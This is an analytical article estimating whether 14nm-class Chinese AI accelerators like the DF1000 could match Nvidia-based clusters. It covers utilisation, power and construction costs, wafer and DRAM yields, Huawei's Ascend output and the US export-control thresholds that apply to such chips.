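Adding chips becomes inefficient when a training step no longer contains enough work for all of them. Processing more text per step would fill the pipeline, but beyond a certain amount the extra text barely improves each update to the model's weights. The operator could also divide each layer among more chips, but this moves the heaviest traffic onto slower links.

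### Failures

Larger clusters also break down more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour and one on 190,000 would stop every 16 minutes. If each interruption wasted five minutes, the smaller cluster would lose about a sixth of its time and the larger one nearly a third.

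Spare servers and faster restarts can reduce these losses. But Dongfang Suanxin hasn't published a failure rate for the DF1000, and memory bonded to a large, hot processor hasn't been used in data centres for long.

### Software and utilization

Waiting, failures and poor software all lower utilization, and even good systems lose most of their peak arithmetic rate. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) describes training software for mixture-of-experts models that averaged 32.9% utilization on clusters of up to 12,288 GPUs and was 13–14% faster than the two systems it was compared with. At the largest size, it sustained 2 EFLOPS (2,000 PFLOPS), or 164 TFLOPS per GPU. If utilization at that size was close to the average, each GPU's peak is about 500 TFLOPS, similar to the DF1000's. Thousands of chips of that speed can evidently work together, although 12,288 is only about a fifteenth of 190,000.

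If H100s reached 40% utilization and DF1000s only 25%, matching the H100 cluster's delivered work would take about 300,000 DF1000s. But ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that training averages 200 operations per byte, which would limit the H100 to 670 TFLOPS and leave the DF1000 at its full 520. Only 129,000 DF1000s would then be needed. That estimate is probably too low, since well-tuned training spends most of its time on matrix multiplications with far more operations per byte.

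Utilization depends heavily on software, where Nvidia has a long lead. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, whose libraries have been tuned for common operations over many years. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and notes that inference software alone can change the speed of the same hardware more than tenfold. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

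This disadvantage doesn't come from the process node, and it can shrink, because Chinese developers who are short of Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix problems in CANN. Dongfang Suanxin has further to go than Huawei, because it is a young company and its reconfigurable circuits need a compiler that can arrange them well for each task. It also isn't clear how ready the DF1000 is for training. City News Service reports that the company plans to introduce chips designed for training in its next generation, but the same article quotes Wei as saying that the current ones already focus on it.

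### What older-node machines have trained

Older-node chips have trained a frontier model before. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 12nm V100s, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020). The model has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token:

$$6 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 300 \times 10^9 \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

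At 20% utilization, 10,000 V100s could do this in about two weeks.

Frontier models now take far more computation to train than GPT-3 did. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a page that collects figures from other sources, counts more than 30 models by mid-2025 that were each trained with around $10^{25}$ operations, over 30 times GPT-3's total. It says training computation grows four to five times a year. Even at the lower rate, a frontier run in 2026 would need about 4,000 times GPT-3's computation.

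China's best example of scaling out an older node is the Sunway supercomputer commonly called OceanLight. Analysts generally believe SMIC made its processors with a 14nm-class process, though the machine's builders haven't published the node. The machine has 102,400 processors, each with a peak of 55.3 TFLOPS in FP16, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). Their combined peak is 5.7 EFLOPS, about the same as that of 5,700 H100s.

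OceanLight's designers built it for scientific simulation, and its memory and network limit its performance in AI. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) reports that each processor has 96 gigabytes of memory but reads only 300 gigabytes a second. That is less than a tenth of an H100's bandwidth. Each group of 256 processors shares 48 outgoing connections. If all of them send data outside the group at once, each gets less than a fifth of its normal speed.

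Ma, He and colleagues nevertheless trained very large models on it (*BaGuaLu*, 2022). They used more than 37 million cores, or about 96,000 processors with 390 cores each, which is nearly the whole machine. They trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 EFLOPS, about 19% of those processors' peak. At that speed, GPT-3's computation would take less than four days, so a 14nm-class machine could have trained a GPT-3-sized model. A run 4,000 times as large as GPT-3's would take about 40 years.

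BaGuaLu's more famous number is 174 trillion parameters. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) lists a model of that size among released models and compares its parameter count to the number of synapses in a human brain. Ma and colleagues claimed only that their system could train a model that large. They didn't produce a finished one, and a mixture of experts doesn't use most of its parameters for any given token. *BaGuaLu-2* achieved twice BaGuaLu's speed with about an eighth as many processors.

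### Huawei's larger systems

Huawei has gone furthest in connecting weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Nvidia chips in one rack. According to ChinaTalk, the Huawei system has nearly twice the peak arithmetic rate, but it costs about $8 million, compared with $2.6 million for Nvidia's, and draws 600 kilowatts, compared with 145. It therefore needs at least twice as much power for the same peak arithmetic rate.

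Any CloudMatrix chip can exchange data with any other at 400 gigabytes a second. Huawei can't maintain that rate between all 8,192 chips in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Epoch AI describes the system as having 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods in total. Huawei advertises a terabyte a second for each chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Traffic to a distant pod may have to queue on shared links, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to work out how much this would slow it. The optical connections between racks also use more power and fail more often than the copper ones within each rack.

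On paper, the 8,192 chips equal only about 4,100 H100s. In September 2026, Huawei announced that its SuperPod technology would soon connect up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the example cluster. But DeepSeek wants to use this data centre to run its models, and The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips. Running a model is easier to divide among chips than training one, because separate servers can answer separate users.

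These Ascend systems show that using more chips can partly make up for weaker ones, but they are only indirect evidence for 14nm because all the chips use 7nm-class processes. Tom's Hardware expects the larger Atlas SuperPoDs, with up to 15,488 chips, to have much worse performance per watt than Nvidia's systems (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). An equally well-designed 14nm system would have even lower performance per watt.

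### Power

The power needed for 190,000 DF1000s depends on their efficiency, which Dongfang Suanxin hasn't published. At the 2 TFLOPS per watt that Wei claimed in 2025, they would draw about 50 megawatts, less than the 70 megawatts that 100,000 H100s draw. At the V100's efficiency they would draw about 240 megawatts, but the standard for the DF1000's module allows only about 1,000 watts each, so together they can't draw more than about 190 megawatts.

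A data centre also has to power everything around the chips. ChinaTalk gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H200s, which draw 5.6 kilowatts themselves, and adds 0.38 kilowatts for the network. That leaves about 620 watts per chip for ordinary processors, fans, voltage conversion and networking. Cooling and other building needs add roughly 11%. If each DF1000 needs the same supporting equipment, the totals in megawatts are:

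| | 100,000 H100s | DF1000s at 2 TFLOPS per watt | DF1000s at 1,000 watts | DF1000s at V100 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70 | 49 | 190 | 237 |
| Rest of servers, and network | 62 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Cooling and building | 15 | 18 | 34 | 39 |
| Total | 147 | 186 | 342 | 394 |

The H100 column agrees well with a real cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus needs about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 watts per chip.

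Even if Wei's efficiency figure is right, the DF1000 cluster could use more power than the H100 cluster, because it needs almost twice as many servers and network connections. The 186 megawatts is a high estimate, though, since fans and voltage converters use less power when the chips do. If the power used by all the supporting equipment fell in proportion to the chips' power, the total would be about 100 megawatts.

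### Electricity and buildings

ChinaTalk puts industrial electricity at about 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 in the United States. At full load, electricity would cost $116 million a year for the H100 cluster in the United States and between $98 million and $207 million for the DF1000 cluster in China, based on the lowest and highest totals in the table.

Subsidies can remove the difference. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips, after technology companies complained that those chips cost more to run. At half price, electricity for even the least efficient DF1000 cluster would cost only about $104 million a year.

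Constructing a data center costs more than its electricity. ChinaTalk estimates construction at $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. The DF1000 cluster's building would cost $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for an H100 cluster in the United States. So an inefficient chip is expensive mainly because its owner has to build more power and cooling capacity. Power is also easier to get in China, since American developers often wait for grid connections and permits.

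### Servers and networks

The price of the DF1000 is unknown, but the cost of the other parts of a cluster suggests how cheap it would have to be. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) attributes 44% of the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network between them and 9% to energy.

Suppose an H100 cluster costs 100 units, divided in this way. A DF1000 cluster needs 1.9 times as many servers and network connections, so those parts would cost about 87 units instead of 46. At the same electricity price, energy would cost between 11 and 24 units. Together, these items would cost 98 to 111 units, excluding the DF1000s themselves.

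This calculation overstates the problem somewhat. The 29% for servers includes the seller's markup, and Chinese manufacturers may charge less. They can also put more chips in each server. But a chip with half the speed still has to cost much less than half as much, because every chip needs a place in a server, a power supply and a network connection, and these don't become cheaper when the chip is slower.

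### The CSET cost model

The best-known argument against older nodes is instead about electricity. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that the energy costs of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". It puts their overall costs at least ten times higher than those of state-of-the-art chips.

The underlying model compares nodes from 90nm to 5nm. It starts from Nvidia's P100, a 16nm chip with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, according to 雷锋网's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). A 5nm chip of the same size would hold 90.7 billion transistors. For the older nodes, Khan and Mann kept all 90.7 billion transistors and let the area grow, so their 16nm "chip" is as large as about six P100s.

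The silicon for this chip costs $238 at 5nm and $331 at 16/12nm, according to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. A 16/12nm wafer costs less than a quarter as much as a 5nm one, but it holds only 12 of the chips instead of 71. At 5nm, design adds $108 per chip and packaging and testing add $80, for a total of $426, according to eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs*. The older node's silicon is only 39% more expensive, so most of its disadvantage must come from electricity.

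Older nodes still use more energy. Foundries claim that each new node cuts the power per transistor by 20–30%, but TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here* points out that this ignores rising resistance in the wires. At face value, the foundries' figures imply that 16nm, three steps behind 5nm, uses two to three times as much power per transistor, which is a serious penalty but well short of a factor of ten.

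The model's most outdated assumption is the price of the chip. Nvidia's buyers pay far more than the cost of manufacture. Epoch AI gives prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. Over three years at full load and 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the least efficient DF1000 cluster would use about $3,900 more electricity per H100-equivalent than the H100 cluster. That is nine times the cost of the model's 5nm chip but only 11% of the H100's price. The extra electricity cost would hardly deter a buyer who can't get H100s. The model better fits a government that pays for both manufacturing and electricity, although it leaves out memory, servers and networks.

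CSET's tenfold figure also doesn't apply to 14nm chips. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) repeats that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as old ones over three years, but a note defines "state-of-the-art" as 16nm or below, which includes 14nm. *Compute is not a commodity* (Buteau) gives a larger figure, 33-fold, without identifying the nodes it compares.

Comparing products sold years apart can make older nodes look even worse. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the 16nm P100. But as on Dally's slide, much of the gain comes from design changes that a new 14nm chip could also use.

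A Chinese operator with domestic chips and cheap power can therefore afford the electricity for a large 14nm cluster. Buying and connecting nearly twice as many chips is harder, and the number needed keeps growing because the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. To keep pace using only the DF1000, a company would need 190,000 chips in the first year, about 480,000 in the second and 1.2 million in the third.

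## Estimating how many chips can be made

A company that wants 190,000 DF1000s needs factories that can make that many. The factories can make only as many as the scarcest input allows, whether that is working logic dies, memory, or the capacity to join them in a package. The number of working dies depends on the supply of logic wafers and the share of dies that work.

### From a wafer to working chips

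Factories make logic and DRAM on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Rectangular dies don't fill a circle, so the usual approximation subtracts the pieces lost at the edge:

$$\text{dies per wafer} \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

Here $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $A$ is the area of one die. A wafer holds about 60 dies of 850 square millimetres each, or 143 dies of 400 square millimetres each.

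At the V100's performance per square millimetre, a DF1000 needs 3,400 square millimetres of logic. If that logic is split across four dies of 850 square millimetres each, one wafer supplies enough dies for 15 DF1000s before any losses, and 190,000 DF1000s take about 12,700 wafers.

Some dies will have defects. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gets 50% on one die gets 25% on a die twice as large. Epoch AI's example of phone-sized dies with a 70% yield corresponds to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. A mature 14nm line should do better. At an assumed 0.1, 43% of 850-square-millimetre dies would work. Spare circuits can rescue some of the rest.

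Small chiplets help because each defect then wastes less silicon. This table divides the same 3,400 square millimetres of logic in three ways:

| Dies in a package | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.26 | Packages per wafer at 0.1 | Packages per wafer at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 850 mm² | 60 | 43% | 11% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 of 425 mm² | 134 | 65% | 33% | 11.0 | 5.5 |
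| 16 of 212 mm² | 287 | 81% | 58% | 14.5 | 10.3 |

Using sixteen small dies instead of four large ones roughly doubles output on the mature process and multiplies it by six on the immature one. This gain depends on testing the dies before assembly. If the manufacturer packaged untested dies at the lower defect density, all sixteen would work in only 3% of packages, the same share as with four large dies.

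Chiplets also have drawbacks. Each needs extra circuits to exchange data with its neighbours, which take up area and power, and each adds another chance for assembly to fail. If the manufacturer attaches 98% of chiplets successfully, 92% of four-chiplet packages work but only 72% of sixteen-chiplet packages. On the mature process, splitting a design into eight chiplets then gives nearly as many good packages per wafer as splitting it into sixteen.

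TechInsights' assessments of SMIC's newest 7nm-class process reflect the same trade-off. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged the process unsuitable for large data-centre dies because too few would work. Two months later, *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) argued that smaller dies and advanced packaging would give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. Yields seem to be low at present. Tom's Hardware reported that four out of five dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator designer, miss their targets, though some could still go into lesser products.

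### The wafers needed to match Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Each DF1000 is equivalent to 0.53 H100s, so matching Nvidia's shipments would take about 44 million DF1000s. At 15 chips per wafer, that would require 2.9 million wafers a year, or about 240,000 a month.

The figure depends heavily on die size and yield. The rows below that include defects also assume that 80% of packages survive assembly, the share Epoch AI uses for Huawei's recent chips. The last row uses the lower estimate of the DF1000's logic area, about 1,900 square millimetres.

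| Logic per package | Defects per cm² | Good packages per wafer | Wafers for 190,000 chips | Wafers a month to match Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dies of 850 mm² | no losses | 15 | 12,700 | 240,000 |
| 4 dies of 850 mm² | 0.1 | 5.2 | 37,000 | 710,000 |
| 16 dies of 212 mm² | 0.1 | 11.6 | 16,000 | 310,000 |
| 4 dies of 850 mm² | 0.26 | 1.3 | 144,000 | 2,750,000 |
| 16 dies of 212 mm² | 0.26 | 8.3 | 23,000 | 440,000 |
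| 4 dies of 475 mm² | 0.1 | 14.7 | 13,000 | 250,000 |

UBS estimated Chinese capacity at 22/28nm and below at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. UBS expected 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026, and reported a Chinese target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027. Even without losses, matching Nvidia would therefore take at least four times the 2026 figure. But UBS wrote of "capacity expansion", so its numbers for 2025 and 2026 may be additions to capacity rather than totals.

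Other estimates are hard to reconcile. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported that China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers a month of 7nm-class and 5nm-class chips and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei Asia counted output and they counted capacity, which may explain part of the difference. But their figure for SMIC's 7nm lines alone is nearly as large as UBS's upper figure for everything at 28nm and below, so the two figures can't both be right if they are both totals.

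SMIC's total capacity is better documented. In the second quarter of 2026, it could process the equivalent of 1.097 million eight-inch wafers a month across all its technologies, according to AnySilicon. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of an eight-inch one, so this is equivalent to about 490,000 of the larger wafers a month. Even if every die worked, matching Nvidia with DF1000s would take half of that capacity, much of which can't make 14nm chips.

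### Who can make 14nm wafers

SMIC started volume production at 14nm in November 2019, on a line considerably smaller than other foundries' lines, according to *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* (Shilov, 2019). SemiMedia later reported that the company planned to reach 15,000 wafers a month. More recent figures usually combine 14nm with newer nodes. The OECD, for instance, groups 7nm, 10nm, 12nm and 14/16nm in one capacity band because all use the same basic transistor, the FinFET, whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin.

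If the line still makes 15,000 wafers a month and Dongfang Suanxin got all of them, the company could produce 930,000 to 2.1 million DF1000s a year at the lower defect density, before any losses from bonding the memory. That is equivalent to 0.5 to 1.1 million H100s, or 2–5% of Nvidia's output. Making the 190,000 chips for one large cluster would take the line between five weeks and two and a half months. The supply of logic wafers is therefore enough for a single cluster but too small to match Nvidia's output.

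SMIC could get more computing power from the same factory space by making 7nm chips. A wafer of Huawei's Ascend 950 dies holds about 36 H100-equivalents before yield losses, compared with 8 for a wafer of DF1000 dies, or about 16 using the lower estimate of the DF1000's logic area. The 7nm advantage disappears only if its yield is very low. At Cambricon's reported 20% yield, the Ascend wafer would deliver about 7 H100-equivalents, the same as a 14nm wafer of small, mostly working dies. A 14nm wafer also needs fewer exposures, so a factory can finish more wafers with the same lithography machines.

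Dongfang Suanxin may nevertheless find 14nm capacity easier to get. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese governments help decide which designers receive advanced wafers, and that Huawei comes first, followed by companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit. A start-up that doesn't need 7nm wafers avoids that queue, if SMIC still uses its 14nm machines to make 14nm chips.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, seems to be skipping 14nm. Its most advanced factory makes 22nm and 28nm chips, and the group is preparing a 7nm process there, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip*. It plans to make a few thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026 and more later. Biren, a Chinese GPU designer, is already using the line for a prototype. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong's factories are running above 100% of their rated capacity, so it has few idle machines for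 other work.

New capacity depends on foreign equipment. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that some machines the company had bought might not be set up as production lines in 2026 because it hadn't been able to buy supporting equipment. He still expected SMIC to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers a month during the year, but Tom's Hardware thinks much of that will be for older technologies.

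### Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei

Huawei's output is the best available guide to what China can make, because the company has first call on domestic factories. Epoch AI estimated it from the memory supply, which runs out before the logic does. Its researchers worked out how many chips each source of memory could equip in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
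| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled before the controls, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese companies had accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 production included 300,000 older chips with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If 20% of packages failed, that production used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same packaging yield, and HBM smuggled in 2025 is enough for another 150,000.

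These sources total 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI then converted them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. For the 910C, which lacks native FP8, it used 16-bit rates. Each 950 counts as about half an H100 and each 910C as nearly four fifths, for a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of the 23 million from Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

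Two of the inputs are weak, though neither could be wrong by enough to close a 25-fold gap. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR, half the total, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimate assumes that unusually high revenue at two distributors came from restricted memory sold at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI itself calls this speculative. The total is consistent with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends.

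Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese HBM. For these, Epoch AI relied on estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, of how many DRAM wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

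Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had reached a similar figure in 2025. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs, while the available logic could have supported more than 5 million of the chips. Even 5 million would equal only about 17% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

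They also expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, and considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference. Huawei has since used slower memory in its prefill chip, the 950PR. The HBM shortage has therefore limited the number of decode and training chips much more than the total number of accelerators.

Demand exceeds even this larger supply. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that 750,000 950PRs won't be enough for Chinese buyers and that the chip's price has risen about 20%. Tom's Hardware has also reported that Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. Production is slow to respond because an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished chip, according to JP Morgan, compared with three months for similar technology at TSMC.

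### From a memory shortage to weaker chips

Epoch AI also asked which part of Huawei's disadvantage matters most. It divided the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors, usable HBM and computing power per gigabyte of HBM:

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | about 200-fold |
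| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | about 100-fold |

In this forecast, Huawei's memory supply grows quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total gap only halves. By 2028, weak chips hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided that year, it would still reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Chips with Chinese HBM would supply 1.4% of the bandwidth that Nvidia ships in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

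Epoch AI also tried a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and turns 30% of them into HBM. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year, still at most 18% of what Nvidia should be making in 2028.

### Whether stacked DRAM avoids the bottleneck

The DF1000 needs no HBM, so in principle its maker can avoid the shortage that limits Huawei, but the chip still needs DRAM. Bonding whole wafers uses one DRAM wafer for every layer on every logic wafer, and ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* describes the chip's memory as having several layers. Matching the H100's 80 gigabytes at the density of DAMO's memory would take roughly three layers. With three layers each, 190,000 chips need 38,000 DRAM wafers before losses.

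Losses raise that considerably. If 90% of the DRAM dies and 95% of the bonds work in each layer, and the 14nm yield and packaging losses are as already assumed, the chips need between 79,000 and 177,000 DRAM wafers, depending on whether the logic dies are small or large. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect CXMT's total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. One large cluster would use at most about half a month of that capacity.

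Production at Nvidia's scale would require about 730,000 DRAM wafers a month before losses, twice CXMT's total. A more realistic basis is the 30,000 wafers a month that CXMT should be devoting to HBM by the end of 2026. If those wafers were used for DF1000s instead, they would support between 200,000 and 460,000 H100-equivalents a year after losses. That would add substantially to China's supply, but Huawei alone makes about twice as much.

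The older node makes the memory problem worse, because a 14nm chip has several times the logic area of a 7nm chip of the same speed, and its designer has to buy and bond DRAM for all of that area.

CXMT also has good reasons to sell its DRAM elsewhere. According to Wang and colleagues, memory was so scarce in early 2026 that the company's operating margin reached about 70%, almost entirely on ordinary products. They expect the shortage to worsen in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO*, buyers have reportedly reserved CXMT's output through the end of 2027, and its share prospectus includes no HBM project. Government pressure could change those priorities, and Wang and colleagues assume it will.

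Tom's Hardware reports that ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, and that only about a quarter of CXMT's HBM3 stacks work, according to SemiAnalysis's model. Bonded memory should keep part of ordinary DRAM's advantage, though it also has stacking losses. It needs its own die design and vertical connections, so CXMT can't simply send Dongfang Suanxin the wafers it makes for laptops.

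Bonding capacity is harder to estimate than wafer capacity because manufacturers don't report it separately. The nearest substitute is the output of YMTC, a Chinese flash memory maker that already uses hybrid bonding in volume. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts YMTC's two factories at about 200,000 wafers a month, with three more planned. If YMTC bonds each of these wafers once, China already has far more bonding experience than 190,000 DF1000s would require. With three layers of memory, those chips would take at most 177,000 bonds in total, but matching Nvidia would take at least 730,000 bonds a month.

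But flash memory is easier to make than an accelerator. Epoch AI points out that flash runs cool and tolerates many defects. In an accelerator, a faulty bond can waste a large processor and several layers of memory. YMTC is also already using its machines to make flash.

Its subsidiary XMC may be a more likely partner for an accelerator designer. XMC makes chips for other firms in two 300-millimetre factories and lists 3D chips among its specialities. In 2024 it appeared to be preparing to become China's first HBM foundry, according to TrendForce's *XMC Initiates IPO Plan, Potentially Becoming China’s First HBM Foundry* (2024). But DIGITIMES Asia's *Wuhan XMC's IPO hits wall* reports that falling earnings and regulatory scrutiny have since delayed its IPO, which could make new production lines harder to fund.

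Chinese companies can still expand bonding capacity faster than advanced lithography capacity, because they can buy most of the bonding machines abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The DF1000, however, needs machines that bond whole wafers, and their main supplier, EV Group, publishes no sales figures. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

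Dongfang Suanxin's approach is most valuable while HBM remains very scarce. If CXMT's HBM production grows as SemiAnalysis expects, Chinese designers will be able to put HBM on many more 7nm chips by 2028. 14nm chips will then have to compete with those 7nm chips for DRAM wafers, while delivering less arithmetic per logic wafer.

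## Finding which restrictions apply to a chip

Making a DF1000 takes logic wafers, DRAM wafers, and machines to process and bond them. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover finished chips, memory and equipment in separate rules, so a chip can fall outside one set of rules and still depend on something that another set restricts. Answering five questions in order shows which restrictions apply to a given chip under the regulations in force in December 2026.

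### Who made the chip, where and with whose technology?

The EAR apply to anything in the United States, to American products anywhere in the world, and to foreign products that contain more than a small share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to advanced chips made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential machines derive from American technology. Almost every advanced factory has such machines, and American companies supply most chip design software.

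TSMC needs a US licence to make a powerful accelerator for a Chinese company, even if the chip never enters the United States. Ordering through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid this requirement, because since 2023 the rule has covered controlled chips for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when installed in a foreign-made server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out.

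If SMIC makes the chip and a Chinese customer buys it, the same rule may still apply legally, because SMIC uses American machines and the EAR also restrict transfers within a country. But in practice the rule doesn't prevent the sale, because the chip crosses no border where officials could stop it and US inspectors have no access to a warehouse in Shanghai.

The rules can still make such a chip risky for buyers elsewhere. In May 2025, BIS published guidance on advanced chips from Chinese designers and gave Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS said these chips were probably designed or made in violation of US rules, and warned that anyone who knowingly buys, uses or services one may be breaking the rules too. Its first announcement said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but BIS soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks.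 China's commerce ministry responded that companies helping to enforce the guidance could be breaking Chinese law.

The guidance probably matters for the DF1000 too, since the chip has a Chinese designer and, on its claimed figures, enough computing power. A cloud company in Malaysia with American suppliers would have to take the guidance seriously and also consider the November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule applies once a data centre provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 1,440 DF1000s, assuming the DF1000s are subject to the EAR.

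The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company, but not what that company may sell. Intellifusion's listing can make it harder for the company to get American design software or components for DeepEyes, but it doesn't ban DeepEyes.

For Huawei and some other listed companies, special versions of the foreign direct product rule cover a wider range of foreign goods. Slides from the Bureau of Industry and Security describe one version from December 2024. It applies when a supplier knows its product will go into a part or machine that one of these companies makes, buys or orders.

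A subsidiary that isn't listed under its own name can still escape restrictions that apply to its listed parent, unless another rule covers the transaction. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule until 9 November 2026. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists an extension of the suspension among new regulations.

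### Does the chip cross the performance thresholds?

Entry 3A090 in the EAR's list of controlled items sets the limits for finished chips. It uses TPP, which multiplies operations per second by bit length, and performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the limits that BIS set in October 2023:

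| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

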